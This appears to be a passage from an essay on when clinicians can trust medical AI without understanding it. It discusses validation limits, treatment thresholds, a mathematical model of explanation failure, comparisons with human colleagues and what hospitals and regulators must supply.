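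Local testing would reveal a problem like this, but Cinà and colleagues point out that trials are slow and expensive and can quickly become outdated. A hospital can't run one every time it changes a lamp or a camera. Staff who know which conditions affect a model can decide when a new test is worthwhile.

A system that predicts outcomes accurately in validation can also be a poor guide to treatment. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld it from patients with asthma, whose lower risk depended on that care.

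London responds that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task on which researchers have validated it. That would prevent the mistake, but only if someone notices that the two tasks differ. A doctor who knows that the model treats asthma as a sign of low risk would notice the difference much more easily.

### Giving reasons to a patient

A third argument is that doctors owe patients reasons for their treatment, and a system's high accuracy is not a reason to treat a particular patient in a particular way. Durán and Jongsma partly agree. They hold that a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but not in acting on it without further thought.

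Their example is a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. When the predicted risk is high, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected.

Suppose the system estimates a 10 per cent risk that a baby has an infection. A doctor who thinks that leaving an infected baby untreated is 20 times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics should treat whenever the risk exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A colleague who thinks it is five times as bad should treat only when the risk exceeds 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The first doctor should therefore treat this baby and the second should not, even if both trust the prediction completely, and both can give the parents their reasons.

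Neither has to know how the system calculated the 10 per cent. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must be able to explain the treatments and what they would mean for the patient, but don't have to explain the algorithm. They note that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand.

The parents may still ask why their baby's risk is 10 per cent. The doctor can tell them how often such predictions have been right, but if a loose sensor produced a false reading, she would need to know which inputs raised the risk to find the mistake. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such algorithms. They, too, point out the gap between justified belief and justified action.

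### Whether explanation is always possible

If understanding is necessary for trust, experts can trust only systems that someone can explain to them. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* to argue that explanation sometimes fails even in ideal conditions, so people may have to rely on trust instead.

In the model, the explainer knows a set of concepts, and the listener knows some of them. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer has to find a shared one to connect it to, trying one at a time. Each attempt has a cost, and success gives both a fixed benefit. Both are honest and motivated, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any explanation that starts from something she knows. In the main version, every concept connects directly to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order.

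If the explainer knows *N* concepts, including the one to be explained, and shares *K* of them with the listener, then:

average number of attempts needed = N / (K + 1)

With 300 concepts and ten shared, this is about 27.

Neither side knows how many concepts they share, so each failed attempt makes them less hopeful. Suppose every amount of overlap seems equally likely at first. The chance of success is then 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. After eight failures it is 1/10, so if success is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, they gain nothing on average by continuing. They may give up even though they share concepts that the explainer has not tried.

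Truong and colleagues therefore show that explanation can fail, though not that it must, between two people who have enough knowledge in common. The conditions are also less ideal than they appear, because the explainer picks concepts blindly and the listener never says what she already knows. A radiologist, by contrast, could shorten the search by asking whether the system had mistaken a rib for a nodule.

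They also argue that more knowledgeable explainers have a harder task, but this assumes that the number of shared concepts stays the same. If the explainer knew 3,000 concepts and shared 100 of them, the average number of attempts would be about 30, hardly more than before.

The rule for giving up can also be too pessimistic, because it compares the effort of an attempt only with the benefit expected from that attempt. Suppose both sides know that exactly ten of the 299 other concepts are shared, and success is worth the effort of 29 attempts. The first attempt has a 3.3 per cent chance of success, so its expected benefit is slightly less than the effort it takes, and under the rule they should not begin. But if they continued until they succeeded, they would need 27 attempts on average, fewer than the 29 that success is worth. This doesn't affect the earlier example, in which the chance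 of success keeps falling.

When an explanation fails, an expert can still reject the output, verify it or rely on validation. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, much as people trust calculators because they are consistently accurate. Their argument suggests that experts will sometimes have to rely on a system without an explanation, though they may still have evidence that it is reliable.

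The value of an explanation also depends on how often people can use it. An explanation that takes half an hour may not be worth a radiologist's time if it covers only one diagnosis, but one that covers a common fault could help her with hundreds of patients.

### How far the comparison with human colleagues goes

Doctors cannot fully explain their own reasoning. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several diseases may not know exactly what led to the decision, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones. Durán and Jongsma cite an argument that people should not expect more transparency from medical AI than they normally expect from each other. If a radiologist can trust a colleague without knowing how he thinks, perhaps she can trust an AI system too.

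But she knows much more about the colleague. They had similar training, so she has a good idea of which scans he will find difficult and what mistakes he might make. A system can make mistakes that no radiologist would, as the COVID-19 models did when they responded to letters on the X-ray. But similar training can also lead her and her colleague to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from a system with different weaknesses may be more useful than his.

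The colleague is also accountable. He could lose his reputation or his licence, which gives him a reason to be careful and to admit when he is unsure. A system has no such reason, so the people who build it and choose to use it have to take responsibility.

Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people, including clinical geneticists and data scientists, for *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*. Most worked on or with software that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of patients' faces. Interviewees said clinicians would need to trust the developers as well as the technology. The researchers compare this to trusting a bridge, which indirectly means trusting the people who designed and built it.

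Finally, she can question her colleague. She might ask whether he would still suspect cancer if the same spot had been there a year ago. His answer may be partly a rationalisation, but he may also mention an earlier scan that she hasn't seen. Language models can answer such questions too, but their answers may not reflect what produced the diagnosis.

In one respect, AI systems are easier to examine than people. Researchers can run a system on thousands of cases with known answers, or change one input and run it again, which a colleague wouldn't have time to do. Hospitals also rely on examinations, licences and years of supervised work as limited validation of a doctor's judgement. The comparison with colleagues is therefore a good argument against demanding complete transparency, but it gives little reason to accept an untested system.

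### What institutions have to supply

Most experts can neither inspect a system nor validate it themselves. In the Swedish trial's AI group, about eight in every 1,000 women had a cancer that was detected at screening or diagnosed in the interval afterwards. A radiologist who wanted to test the system on 100 cancers would therefore need to follow about 12,500 women for two years. If screening detected 80 of the cancers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. That range includes the trial's results both with and without AI, so she still could not tell whether the system helped.

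Hospitals and regulators therefore have to arrange the tests and tell experts what the results cover. London proposes stating the tasks for which a system has proved accurate, much as regulators state the conditions for which doctors can prescribe a drug. An expert would also need to know which patients and equipment the tests included, where the correct answers came from, and how accuracy varied between groups. She could then recognise a patient to whom the results may not apply.

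She needs current information too. A hospital can pool cases from all its doctors to check whether accuracy has changed, which no doctor could detect alone. Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors can help by reporting explanations that look wrong, since a strange explanation in one case may indicate a fault that affects many. Someone must be responsible for investigating these reports and withdrawing the system if necessary.

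AI systems for rare diseases are harder to test, because one hospital may see only a few patients with each disease. The developers of the facial software need photographs from around the world to train it, and testing it on the rarest disorders would also require international cooperation. Hallowell and colleagues recommend randomised trials or systems of accountability, transparency and responsibility. When there are too few patients for a convincing trial, institutions should tell clinicians how little evidence there is.

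Mattioli and Pelillo argue that patients need to trust doctors to interpret AI results responsibly, doctors need to trust the tools, and institutions need to trust that the tools can meet professional and ethical standards. These judgements may all depend on the same evidence. If a developer tests a system, a regulator approves it based on that test and a hospital buys it because of the approval, a doctor may think three organisations have tested the system when only the developer has. She can check by asking each organisation which cases it tested the system on and how it knew the correct answers.
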